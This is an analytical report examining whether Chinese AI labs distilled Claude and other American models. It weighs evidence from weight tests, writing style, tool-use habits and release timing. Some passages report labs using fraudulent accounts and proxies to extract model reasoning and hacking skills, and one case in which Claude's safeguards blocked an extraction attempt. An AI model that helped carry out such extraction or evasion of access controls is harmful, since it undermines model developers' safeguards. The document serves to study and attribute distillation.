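The Chinese embassy in Washington called the April accusation "pure slander", according to PC Gamer, and dismissed the September advisory as an attack on China's AI development. The Next Web reports that none of the six companies answered requests for comment on the advisory. Neither the denials nor the silence is evidence of what the labs did.

Many of the other replies concern whether distillation is wrong. Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) calls it a widely accepted industry technique. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes researchers who, after Kratsios's July statement, called the charge "political" and "reckless" and pointed out that nobody holds copyright in a model's output. On 24 July Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang,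 published a letter, also signed by Meta and Microsoft, urging policymakers not to confuse normal development methods with unauthorised data collection. Nvidia sells chips to AI developers and would lose business if governments restricted them further.

These replies may be right about the law. A specialist in Chinese intellectual property told Caixin Global that American companies had chosen to lobby rather than sue because neither country's law clearly defines distillation. But a lab can depend heavily on a source it used lawfully, so the legal question has little bearing on how the labs succeeded.

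A more relevant objection is that it is hard to tell who is behind an account. Lawfare explains that the proxy services the labs allegedly used also serve students, professors, programmers and hobbyists, so an account that hides its location in China may not belong to a lab. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told the Associated Press (2026) that separating unauthorised distillation from legitimate requests would be like "looking for needles in an enormous haystack". Anthropic could have mistaken some ordinary customers for labs, but it would have to be wrong about nearly all its evidence for the labs to have had no significant contact with Claude.

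### Did Moonshot have time to distil Fable 5?

The day after Kratsios's statement, Moonshot employee Randy Xian replied that Fable 5 had gone public on 1 July and K3 had launched on 15 July. "We trained a brand new frontier model in JUST 15 DAYS," Xian joked. SiliconANGLE (2026) quotes an expert who made the same calculation in earnest, and reports that Nathan Lambert was also sceptical.

The 15-day count starts too late, because Anthropic first launched Fable 5 on 9 June, 37 days before Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July. Xian and the expert both date public access from 1 July, so the model may have been hard to reach for part of June, but Moonshot could have had more than 15 days.

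Even five weeks is far too short to design and pretrain a model with 2.8 trillion weights, so Moonshot must have done most of the work on K3 before Fable 5 was available outside Anthropic. But it could have added Fable 5's answers quickly during post-training. Epoch AI notes that about four billion tokens are enough to distil R1 into another model, and that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens from Claude. If those tokens came from MiniMax's 13 million exchanges, each exchange yielded about 7,700. At that rate, Moonshot's average of 250,000 exchanges a day would produce four billion tokens in just over two days.

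Training on them would also be fast. Moonshot pretrained K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens, nearly 4,000 times as many. If that took three months, one pass through four billion tokens on the same machines would take roughly half an hour. Choosing the data and testing the result would take much longer, but a lab could do both in a few weeks. Fable 5 costs $50 per million tokens of output, according to Fortune (2026), so four billion would cost about $200,000 at the full price.

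The timing argument rules out Moonshot having built K3 from Fable 5, but not its having used Fable 5's answers near the end of K3's development. Late additions can matter a great deal, because post-training shapes much of what a model can do. The argument also doesn't cover older American models, which Moonshot could have been querying for months.

Anthropic's own September report gives a stronger reason for doubt. Only one of the distillation cases it describes involved Fable 5. The lab in that case, Z.ai, gave up on Fable 5 because the model's safeguards spoiled its attempts to extract hacking skills. Moonshot's campaign, as Anthropic describes it, mainly targeted the Opus models, although it ran from May to July and so covered the weeks before K3's release.

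The US agencies, by contrast, say K3's training included significant amounts of Fable 5 data. Both accounts could be true if Moonshot bought Fable 5 transcripts from a reseller, or if the agencies have evidence that Anthropic lacks or chose not to publish. But Anthropic has records of who used Fable 5 and a strong reason to report a theft of its best model. So far, the claim that Moonshot distilled Opus is considerably better supported than the claim that it distilled Fable 5.

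### What distillation can and cannot supply

Distillation suits post-training because a good base model already has much of the knowledge it needs. Worked answers teach it how to use that knowledge, such as how to divide a long task into steps, check a calculation or recover from a failed command. Pretraining needs far more text on far more subjects. Even 100 billion tokens would be less than 1% of what Moonshot used to pretrain K2. Alibaba's 151 million exchanges might contain over a trillion tokens at the same average length, but many of them probably repeat the same long documents and programs.

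Distillation can transfer much of a model's ability, but less of it to smaller students. R1 scored 97.3% on MATH, and the Qwen students that DeepSeek distilled from it scored 93.9% with 14 billion weights and 83.9% with only 1.5 billion. The smallest student kept much less of R1's ability on the harder AIME problems. Epoch AI would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher could keep the same broad abilities. This limit matters little for a model as large as Kimi K3, but it means that distillation doesn't remove the cost of building and running a large model.

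Savings across a wide range of tasks are harder to estimate than savings on one benchmark. Epoch AI cites Olmo 3, an open model that outperformed others of its size with a sixth of the training tokens. Its developers combined distillation with other improvements, so sixfold is an upper limit on what distillation contributed. Another clue is that users preferred GPT-5 to OpenAI's smaller, much cheaper GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, although small models often do worse on questions that require a lot of factual knowledge. From such evidence, Epoch AI guesses that distillation makes a tenfold gap in computing power several times smaller but doesn't close it.

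Lambert thinks distillation matters less as the Chinese models approach the frontier and as training shifts to reinforcement learning, which requires suitable practice tasks, the computing power to run them and a way to check the results. Lambert argues that if copying answers were enough, anyone could catch up with GLM or Kimi K3 by training on their outputs, and nobody has. This is a good argument because open-weight models are ideal for distillation. Anyone can run them without a fraudulent account and read their reasoning in full.

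It shows that distillation is not enough by itself, but distillation may still contribute a lot. Fortune reports that Thinking Machines, an American company, used Kimi K2.5 to generate early post-training data for its model Inkling. Good answers from another model can give a lab a better starting point for its own reinforcement learning. A stronger model can also grade attempts or write practice tasks, as Anthropic says Claude did for Z.ai, so labs can combine distillation with reinforcement learning.

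Z.ai's GLM-5.3 shows how hard it is to separate the two. Anthropic says that before the model's release, Z.ai tried to extract hacking skills from another American lab's top model and used Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade the answers. Anthropic later warned that GLM-5.3 rivalled its own Mythos at hacking. Mythos isn't open to the public, and Anthropic has not seen any of the labs try to distil it, so Z.ai can't easily have copied the ability from there. GLM-5.3 may have gained a good deal from the other lab's model, or Z.ai may have trained it largely on the hacking challenges it had built from public records of software flaws.

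### A shared source without a plan

Distillation could synchronise the labs without any cooperation between them. Suppose five competitors each decide separately to train on the best model they can access. When Anthropic releases a better Claude, all five get a better teacher on the same day. If each needs two to four months to collect answers and train on them, their next models will improve within about two months of one another. A lab can respond quickly to such a release, as MiniMax did when it switched to a new Claude within 24 hours.

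Resold transcripts could make the labs' models even more alike. Some of the accounts that Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, which Anthropic takes as a sign that different companies often use the same proxy networks. Operators of these networks sometimes save customers' conversations with Claude and sell them, and they could sell the same transcripts to several labs. MiniMax allegedly set up its own proxy service through a company with no visible connection to it, and offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. Anthropic infers that MiniMax wanted the conversations as training data, though it may also have profited from reselling access.

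All five labs' alleged contact with Claude therefore counts as a hidden shared source. Claude could have made their models better at the same tasks at about the same time, and given them some of the same habits. Finding out whether it did so to any great extent requires testing the models themselves.

### Stolen secrets and stolen weights

Querying a model, even through a false account, is different from stealing a company's confidential files or the model itself. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. In 2022 and 2023 he copied more than a thousand confidential files, mainly about the chips, networks and software of the supercomputers on which Google trains AI, while secretly working with two Chinese startups. Neither startup was one of the five labs. In 2022 Xiaolang Zhang, a former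 Apple engineer, pleaded guilty to stealing secrets from Apple's self-driving car project as he prepared to join a Chinese carmaker's subsidiary.

AI developers' own systems are vulnerable too. The New York Times reported in 2024 that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and taken details of the company's technology from employees' discussions. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models, and the company believed the hacker was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government.

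No public evidence connects any of these thefts to a released Chinese language model. Ding's files could have helped someone run a large computing centre more efficiently, but they didn't explain how to train a model like R1 or K3. Such evidence would be hard to find even if it existed. Stolen advice about which experiments to avoid, for instance, might save a lab months without being detectable in the finished model. Most of the lab's staff might not know where the advice came from, as in Kurchatov's project.

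The distillation campaigns are evidence against the theft of Claude's weights. A lab that had the weights of Opus 4.8 could run the model on its own computers and read its hidden reasoning. It would have little reason to rotate through 273 fraudulent accounts to trick Claude into revealing that reasoning, as Z.ai allegedly did in June. The campaigns aren't evidence against the theft of training methods, because a lab could use stolen methods and distil as well.

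### Restricted chips

Chow reports that Kratsios also accused Moonshot of obtaining restricted Nvidia chips abroad. If true, this would breach American export rules, but a company with thousands of extra chips would still have to work out how to train a frontier model on them.

The more chips Moonshot had, however, the less it needed Claude to come as close to the frontier as it did, as the earlier comparison of a fivefold and a tenfold gap in computing power showed. Both accusations can be true, since Anthropic points out that large-scale distillation also takes advanced chips. But they partly compete as explanations of K3's performance, and chips that only Moonshot obtained would not explain why the other four labs improved at about the same time.

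## Which tests could separate the explanations, and what have they found?

Anyone can examine the Chinese labs' published weights and read their models' answers, so outsiders don't have to rely entirely on Anthropic's account records or the labs' own reports. Researchers have developed several tests for whether one model descends from another or learned from it. Release dates, restrictions on access and other labs' results are further evidence.

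### Comparing weights

If a lab built its model from another company's weights, the two models' weights would still be related after much further training. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) devised a way to detect this relationship in *Independence Tests for Language Models*. They call two models independent if their training began from separately chosen random numbers.

Each layer of a language model contains thousands of small computing units in an arbitrary order. A developer could swap unit 7 with unit 12, along with their connections, and the model would give the same answers. Two models with separate random starts therefore have no reason to keep similar units in the same positions. Further training changes the units but leaves them where they are. The test pairs the h units in one model's layer with the most similar units in the other's, and calculates

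r = 1 − 6Σd² / (h(h² − 1)),

where d is the difference in position between two paired units. If every unit pairs with the one in its own position, r is 1. If a layer has four units, and units 1, 2, 3 and 4 pair with units 3, 1, 4 and 2, r is 0, the average for unrelated models. The test then works out how likely such a value would be by chance and combines the results from all the layers.

Zhu and colleagues tried this on 21 models with the same design as Llama, Meta's family of open-weight models. Of the 210 possible pairs, 69 were related, and the test identified all 69. One descendant had been trained on a further 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the number Meta had used for Llama 2. The test also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, descended from Llama 2.

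A copier could defeat this version of the test by shuffling the units. Zhu and colleagues therefore made a second version that uses each unit's two sets of incoming weights. A copier must shuffle both sets in the same way or the model stops working properly. The second version pairs the units by each set separately and checks whether the two pairings agree. It still recognised a descendant of Llama 2 when the researchers retrained any one of 32 layers from scratch.

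Zhu and colleagues trained two models on the same data from different random starts and compared them at four stages with four tests. One of the 16 p-values fell below 0.05, about as many as chance would produce, so the shared data did not raise the rate of false positives. This matters for the Chinese labs, which all train their models on much the same web text.

Methods that compare models' internal behaviour are less reliable for telling copying from shared training data. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *TokenPrint*, gave 32 open-weight models 250 factual prompts and compared the words that each model's internal state pointed towards. The overlap was 0.48 between models trained separately on identical data, but only 0.39 between models that developers had adapted from the same base. Correcting for differences in vocabulary changed these figures to 0.35 and 0.33. By this measure, shared data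 can look as much like copying as shared weights do. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) makes the same criticism, and adds that weight comparisons may fail after very large changes to a model.

Tests that compare models' weights can separate copied weights from the other explanations, but they cannot detect distillation. A student model starts from its own random weights, so Zhu and colleagues count it as independent of its teacher. The tests therefore cannot distinguish distillation from ripe knowledge, since both would produce unrelated weights.

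The tests could still settle part of the dispute. Anyone could use them to check the rumour that other Chinese labs start from DeepSeek's base models, though the method would probably need adapting to mixture-of-experts designs. Only Anthropic could compare Kimi K3's published weights with Claude's. Anthropic has accused the labs of querying Claude, not of taking the model's weights.

If the weights of a suspected copy are unpublished, a developer may be able to test for copying by using the order in which its own model saw its training texts. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) describes such tests. They are expensive, and an outsider could verify the result only if the developer disclosed some of that order, such as the sequence of Wikipedia articles.

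### The dispute over Yi-34B

In November 2023, a user of Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, asked the Chinese startup 01.AI to rename two components of its model Yi-34B. The new names would let software written for Meta's Llama 2 run Yi too. Several news outlets then reported that 01.AI had concealed a connection with Llama, and in February 2024 The New York Times wrote that some of the technology in 01.AI's system came from Llama.

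EleutherAI, a research group that has also released open models, replied that the newspaper had misread the request. A component's name doesn't affect what it does. Yi did use Llama 2's architecture, but Meta had not invented the main parts of it. Google researchers had introduced the activation function and grouped-query attention, and in 2021 researchers at Zhuiyi Technology, a Chinese company, had published Llama 2's method of marking each token's position. Meta had disclosed almost nothing about its training data, so 01.AI had to build its own data set and training system.

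A shared architecture is therefore poor evidence of copying, because many labs would have chosen the same published parts anyway. At most it shows that the labs used the same openly published source. The same is true of the 61 layers that Kimi K2 shares with DeepSeek-V3. It would have been much more serious if Yi's weights had descended from Llama's, which a weight test could have checked.

### Whose style do the models write in?

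Distillation might leave traces in a model's writing. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a trained classifier could identify with high accuracy which language model wrote an answer, even after the researchers had shuffled the words. A model distilled from a closed model might write like its teacher, while one built from public knowledge alone might have its own style or resemble public text.

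In the broadest test so far, *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) had 34 models from 11 labs write 2,542 stories, news articles and opinion pieces, then asked other models to name the lab behind each one. The three best detectors, Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, were right at least about 98% of the time for texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but at most 35% of the time for texts from the other eight labs.

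All three attributed at least 89% of the texts by Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 to Claude, and most of the texts by Qwen3.8 Max and MiniMax M3 to OpenAI's GPT.

Some of these mistakes are weak evidence about the models' origins, because a detector may default to a famous name when it can't identify the real author. Fable 5.2's knowledge, for example, ends in June 2026, before K3 and GLM-5.3 came out. Opus 5.5 and Argon also attributed about nine in ten texts by the much older Kimi K2 to Claude, although they found few of Claude's particular traits in those texts.

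K3 and GLM-5.3 are a stronger case. All three detectors pointed to the same dry wit in their texts as in Claude's, and Argon also noted the same spaces around dashes. These traits were much rarer in earlier Kimi and GLM models. Desai and colleagues found the same shift in a separate statistical analysis of style, even after allowing for how densely most recent models write. The two models therefore probably do write more like Claude than their predecessors did.

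The timing of the change in Moonshot's models is also suggestive. Fable 5.2 correctly attributed 77% of the texts by Kimi K2.6, released in April, to Moonshot. Texts by K3, released in July, resembled Claude's, and Anthropic alleges that Moonshot's largest campaign took place between May and July. But Moonshot could also have picked up the style from Claude's writing on the public web, from data it bought, or from another open-weight model.

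Alibaba's results fit Anthropic's account less well. Anthropic attributes far more exchanges to Alibaba than to any other lab, yet Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 detected few or no Claude traits in Qwen3.8 Max. Alibaba may have used Claude mainly for programming and reasoning, which need not affect how a model writes an opinion piece. Style is therefore a poor guide to how much a lab used a source, and a worse guide to how much the source improved its model.

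Joachim Schaeffer, a co-author of the August 2026 paper "Stolen Thoughts", said that he and his colleagues had seen behaviour consistent with distillation but had no proof of it, according to The Stack's *Might Chinese labs have uncovered this reasoning-block decryption method first?*

### Models that give the wrong name

People sometimes accuse a lab of distillation because its model answers "Anthropic" or "OpenAI" when asked who made it. Such mistakes are common. *Just Ask* (2026) found that 11 of 41 models named the wrong developer at least once, including models from Mistral and the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit. The wrong answers in *STEMMA* (2026) were mostly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

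A model can learn the wrong name even if its developer never queried a rival's model. The web contains many chatbot conversations, and a model trained on them may learn that the usual answer to "Who made you?" is OpenAI. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024) likewise attributes some confusion between models to general training data that mentions popular ones.

The figures from *Just Ask* suggest that such an answer is weak evidence of distillation. If 27% of models would name the wrong developer even without distillation, and every distilled model would do so, the likelihood ratio would be 1/0.27, or about 3.7. The real ratio could be lower, since a lab that distils a rival's model can easily delete the rival's name from the data.

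### Optional steps and shared mistakes

Choices that the task does not require are a better place to look for copying. *When Agents Look the Same* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared how 18 models handled 150 simulated customer-service requests for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. The models could use tools, such as one for looking up a booking. If every successful model used a tool on a given task, the study treated that tool as necessary and compared the models only on the other tools.

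In one task, Claude and Kimi K2 Thinking both began by searching for a customer by email address, but GPT-5 completed the task without that step. Overall, Kimi K2 Thinking matched Claude Sonnet 4.5's optional choices 82.6% of the time, compared with 81.0% for Claude Opus 4.1, which is from the same company as Sonnet 4.5, and 71.3% for GPT-5.

Yang and colleagues also checked that their method could detect distillation. They trained a small Qwen model on 200 of Claude's completed tasks. The Qwen model's overall similarity to Claude in tool use rose from 0.59 to 0.72, while its similarity to DeepSeek-R1, which was not used as a teacher, fell from 0.64 to 0.59.

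The evidence about Kimi is less consistent than the headline figure suggests. The ordinary version of Kimi K2 agreed with Claude only 70.2% of the time, slightly less than GPT-5 did. So two versions of one lab's model can differ as much as models from different labs. If Kimi had inherited Claude's habits, we would also expect the two to remain alike when both failed a task, just as scholars use shared errors to tell whether one manuscript was copied from another. But on failed tasks, Kimi K2 Thinking's optional choices were slightly closer to GPT-5's (0.39) than to Claude's (0.36).

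### Looking for a particular teacher

Instead of judging a finished model by itself, Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, compare it with an earlier version. They take texts written by each possible teacher and measure how badly each version predicts them, on average, token by token. The teacher's score is

score = earlier version's error − later version's error.

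If the earlier version has an error of 1.4 on R1's texts and the later one has an error of 0.9, R1's score is 0.5. The teacher with the highest score is the most likely source of whatever the developer added between the two versions. Comparing with an earlier version corrects for some teachers' texts being easier to predict than others.

The method correctly identified the teacher from four candidates for all 19 small models that Rawat and colleagues had distilled themselves. It also identified R1 from ten candidates as the teacher of seven publicly released students. It was less accurate at deciding whether the teacher was among the candidates at all. Accuracy on that task was 83% for new students of the teachers used to set the threshold, but only 60.5% for new teachers, compared with 50% for guessing.

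Given only R1's final answers, without its reasoning, the method failed to identify R1 in every case. This is a serious problem for outsiders who suspect that a lab distilled Claude or GPT, because Anthropic and OpenAI hide their models' full reasoning. The two companies could run the test themselves on the Chinese labs' open-weight models.

Rawat and colleagues found signs that Alibaba trained QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from March 2025, on R1's outputs. They compared it with a preview from November 2024, which predates R1, and R1 was clearly the best match. If they are right, two of the five labs had an open shared source, since DeepSeek had published R1's weights.

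The evidence that DeepSeek in turn trained R1 on OpenAI's o1 is more doubtful. R1 showed a strong preference for characters outside the basic keyboard set, which o1 also uses often. This habit is arbitrary, so sharing it is useful evidence of copying. However, the earlier DeepSeek model available for comparison was old and much smaller, and o1's reasoning was hidden. The method also ranked R1 and QwQ's preview as the most likely teachers of GPT-OSS, an open-weight model from OpenAI. These models may have influenced one another so much that the test can't show which were the teachers. Rawat and colleagues, one of whom works at OpenAI, call these results preliminary.

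The test is very sensitive to contact. In one experiment, the right teacher stood out after the student had trained on only 32 examples. A lab could therefore test positive after copying almost nothing, so a positive result would not show how much it had learned.

### Does progress follow a paper, a release or access?

If the knowledge was ripe, a lab's models should improve fairly steadily as the lab gains chips and experience. If the lab depended on a published method or an open-weight model, its models should improve after that release, once it has had time to train a new one. If it depended on a closed model, its models should improve after it gets access to that model.

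There are examples of both kinds of dependence. QwQ-32B came out two months after R1 and seems to have learned from it. MiniMax allegedly switched to a new Claude as soon as it appeared, and Kimi's writing changed around the time of Moonshot's alleged campaign.

Timing is easy to misread because important releases are so frequent. If American labs release a major model every six weeks, every Chinese release will follow an American one by six weeks or less, even if the two are unrelated. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 appeared one week after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, too soon for Z.ai to have learned much from it. Stimulus diffusion, in which a lab picks up an idea from elsewhere but works out the method itself, makes timing even harder to interpret.

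Developers save copies of a model throughout training. These copies would be far more informative than release dates, but only the labs have them. If Moonshot's copies showed K3's abilities jumping just after Moonshot added a batch of Claude's answers to the training data, that would be strong evidence that the answers contributed. A similar jump before Moonshot added any of those answers would point to its own methods.

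### What happens when access ends?

Cutting the labs off from a suspected source should slow them noticeably only if they depended on it. American restrictions haven't provided a clean test because, by Anthropic's account, the labs still reached Claude through proxy services.

Epoch AI notes that American companies could instead keep their best models to themselves or selected customers, which would make it harder to keep up by distillation. Anthropic has done this with Mythos. In August, Z.ai said its new GLM-5.3 matched Mythos 5 in cybersecurity, To Vima reports. Anthropic had announced the first version of Mythos four months earlier, and scaling01 had expected Z.ai to need eight or nine months to match that version overall.

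Anthropic's warning about the model makes the claim more credible, but Anthropic also argues for tighter restrictions on Chinese labs. In addition, Z.ai rated its previous model more highly than CAISI did. Even if the claim is right, it shows only that Z.ai did not need Mythos, because the lab may still have drawn on other American models.

Cybersecurity is also one of the easier subjects for a model to learn without a teacher. A program can check whether an attack worked, so a lab can train one by trial and error. Withholding a model might matter more for work that is hard to check automatically, such as writing a good report.

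A general slowdown would be just as difficult to interpret. Moonshot's best model fell further behind the frontier between July and November. This might mean that American defences against distillation had begun to work, but it might equally mean that Moonshot was short of chips or that the American labs had sped up.

### Labs with the same opportunities

Companies in Europe and South Korea can openly buy access to Claude and GPT, and can download DeepSeek's and Moonshot's models. If either were enough to reach the frontier, the best open-weight models would come from many countries, but most are Chinese. SK Telecom's A.X K2 shows that a Korean company could become competitive by using published methods. Others did not, which suggests that money, chips and skill made much of the difference.

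This comparison is imperfect because companies outside China may have been more reluctant to break American suppliers' terms. Elon Musk's company xAI is an apparent exception. Desai and colleagues note Musk's testimony that xAI had "partly" distilled OpenAI's models, and their detectors attributed most texts by xAI's Grok 4.7 to GPT. Epoch AI suspects that Grok 3 and 4 were inefficient for their size, which suggests that access to a strong teacher model does not guarantee efficient training.

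Comparisons between Chinese labs point the same way. SenseTime allegedly bought transcripts of Claude's conversations but is not among the five labs near the frontier. Moonshot allegedly had less than a sixth as many exchanges with Claude as Alibaba between May and July, yet its K3 model ranked above every other Chinese model at release. But the number of exchanges is only a rough measure of use.

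Another test compares models' similarity to Claude with their ability. In late 2025, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max and Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking had almost identical scores on Epoch AI's index. In Yang and colleagues' tests, Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with Claude on 82.6% of optional choices, while Qwen3-235B, another large Qwen model from that year, agreed on only 68.1%. If Qwen3-Max resembled Qwen3-235B, Alibaba reached Moonshot's level with a model that didn't share Claude's habits. Alibaba could still have distilled GPT or concealed what it learned from Claude.

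Even a clear link between access and success would not by itself show that distillation caused the success. The most skilled and richest labs are also the best equipped to run large distillation campaigns, so they might lead in both access and success even if distillation contributed little.

### Rebuilding a model from its recipe

One test would be for an independent team to follow a Chinese lab's published report, using similar computing power and no answers from American models. If the team's model came close to the original, published knowledge would have been enough to build it. A failure would be harder to interpret, because the lab might have relied on a hidden source or on its own good data and experience.

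The near-reproduction of AlphaFold 2 shows that outsiders can sometimes rebuild an advanced system. Frontier language models are harder to rebuild, partly because the Chinese labs don't publish their training data. The Allen Institute publishes far more about Olmo 3, but even this model doesn't clearly show what a team can do without using rivals' outputs.

In *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?*, Adhikesaven, Sun and Min (2026) used an AI system to trace the models and data sets behind four unusually well-documented releases. They found 1,060 dependencies, some of them eight steps removed from the finished model. The Allen Institute used Alibaba's Qwen3 32B to produce training examples for Olmo 3 and to judge its answers. The training data for another open model, DR Tulu, traced back to Claude Sonnet 3.7 through someone else's work. In several cases the developers had not known about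 the dependencies.

Anyone who rebuilt Olmo 3 would therefore benefit from whatever Alibaba put into Qwen, perhaps including distilled answers. These findings also weaken the tests based on style and habits. Two models may resemble Claude because both developers used the same public data set, which someone else produced with Claude's help. Adhikesaven and colleagues count only what developers disclosed, so the true number of dependencies is probably higher.

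A fairer experiment would build the model twice, with and without the suspected teacher. Rawat and colleagues' training runs illustrate this on a small scale. A Qwen model with three billion weights scored 39.8% on MATH500, a set of competition problems, before distillation and 53.4% after training on 1,000 answers from GPT-OSS-120B. When it was trained instead on a Llama model's answers to the same questions, it scored 42.6%. Five of the 24 student models they trained did not reliably improve on the models they started from.

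To isolate the teacher's contribution, a lab should give the version trained without the teacher the same amount of training on answers from another source, since extra training of any kind may help. Doing this for a model as large as K3 would be extremely expensive, but a lab could run the test more cheaply on post-training alone, starting both versions from the same base model.

### Different designs and changing ranks

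The labs' models differ in design, and Moonshot and Z.ai have overtaken DeepSeek in the rankings. The different designs are evidence against the labs having copied a single set of stolen weights, but not against distillation, because a model trained on another model's outputs can have any internal design. The changes in rank suggest that each lab adds something of its own, since a source equally available to all five would not explain why one overtook another. They could also reflect differences in chips or in access to American models.

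### The tests side by side

| Test | If knowledge was ripe | If the source was open | If the source was hidden | Evidence so far | Main risk of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Unrelated | Related if a lab started from published weights | Related after theft, unrelated after distillation | Very accurate on Llama models | Misses distillation |
| Outputs and habits | Few shared quirks | Quirks from public text or open models | Quirks of a closed model | K3 and GLM-5.3 write like Claude, Qwen3.8 Max and MiniMax M3 like GPT | Web text full of chatbot output |
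| Timing | Steady progress | Gains after a publication | Gains after access to a rival's model | Examples of both kinds of gain | So many releases that some will coincide |
| Lost access | Little change | Little change | Slower progress | Z.ai says it matched Mythos 5 in cybersecurity | Access through proxies or to other models |
| Comparison groups | Capable labs succeed with or without the source | Labs that use the open source do better | Labs with secret access do better | Access alone has not been enough | Stronger labs may also distil more |
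| Rebuilding | Several recipes work | The published recipe works | The published recipe falls short | Partial successes, often with other models' help | Missing data or skill can look like a hidden source |
| Design and rank | Varied designs, changing ranks | Shared published parts | Similar designs after theft, any design after distillation | Mixed designs and changing ranks | Unequal chips or access |
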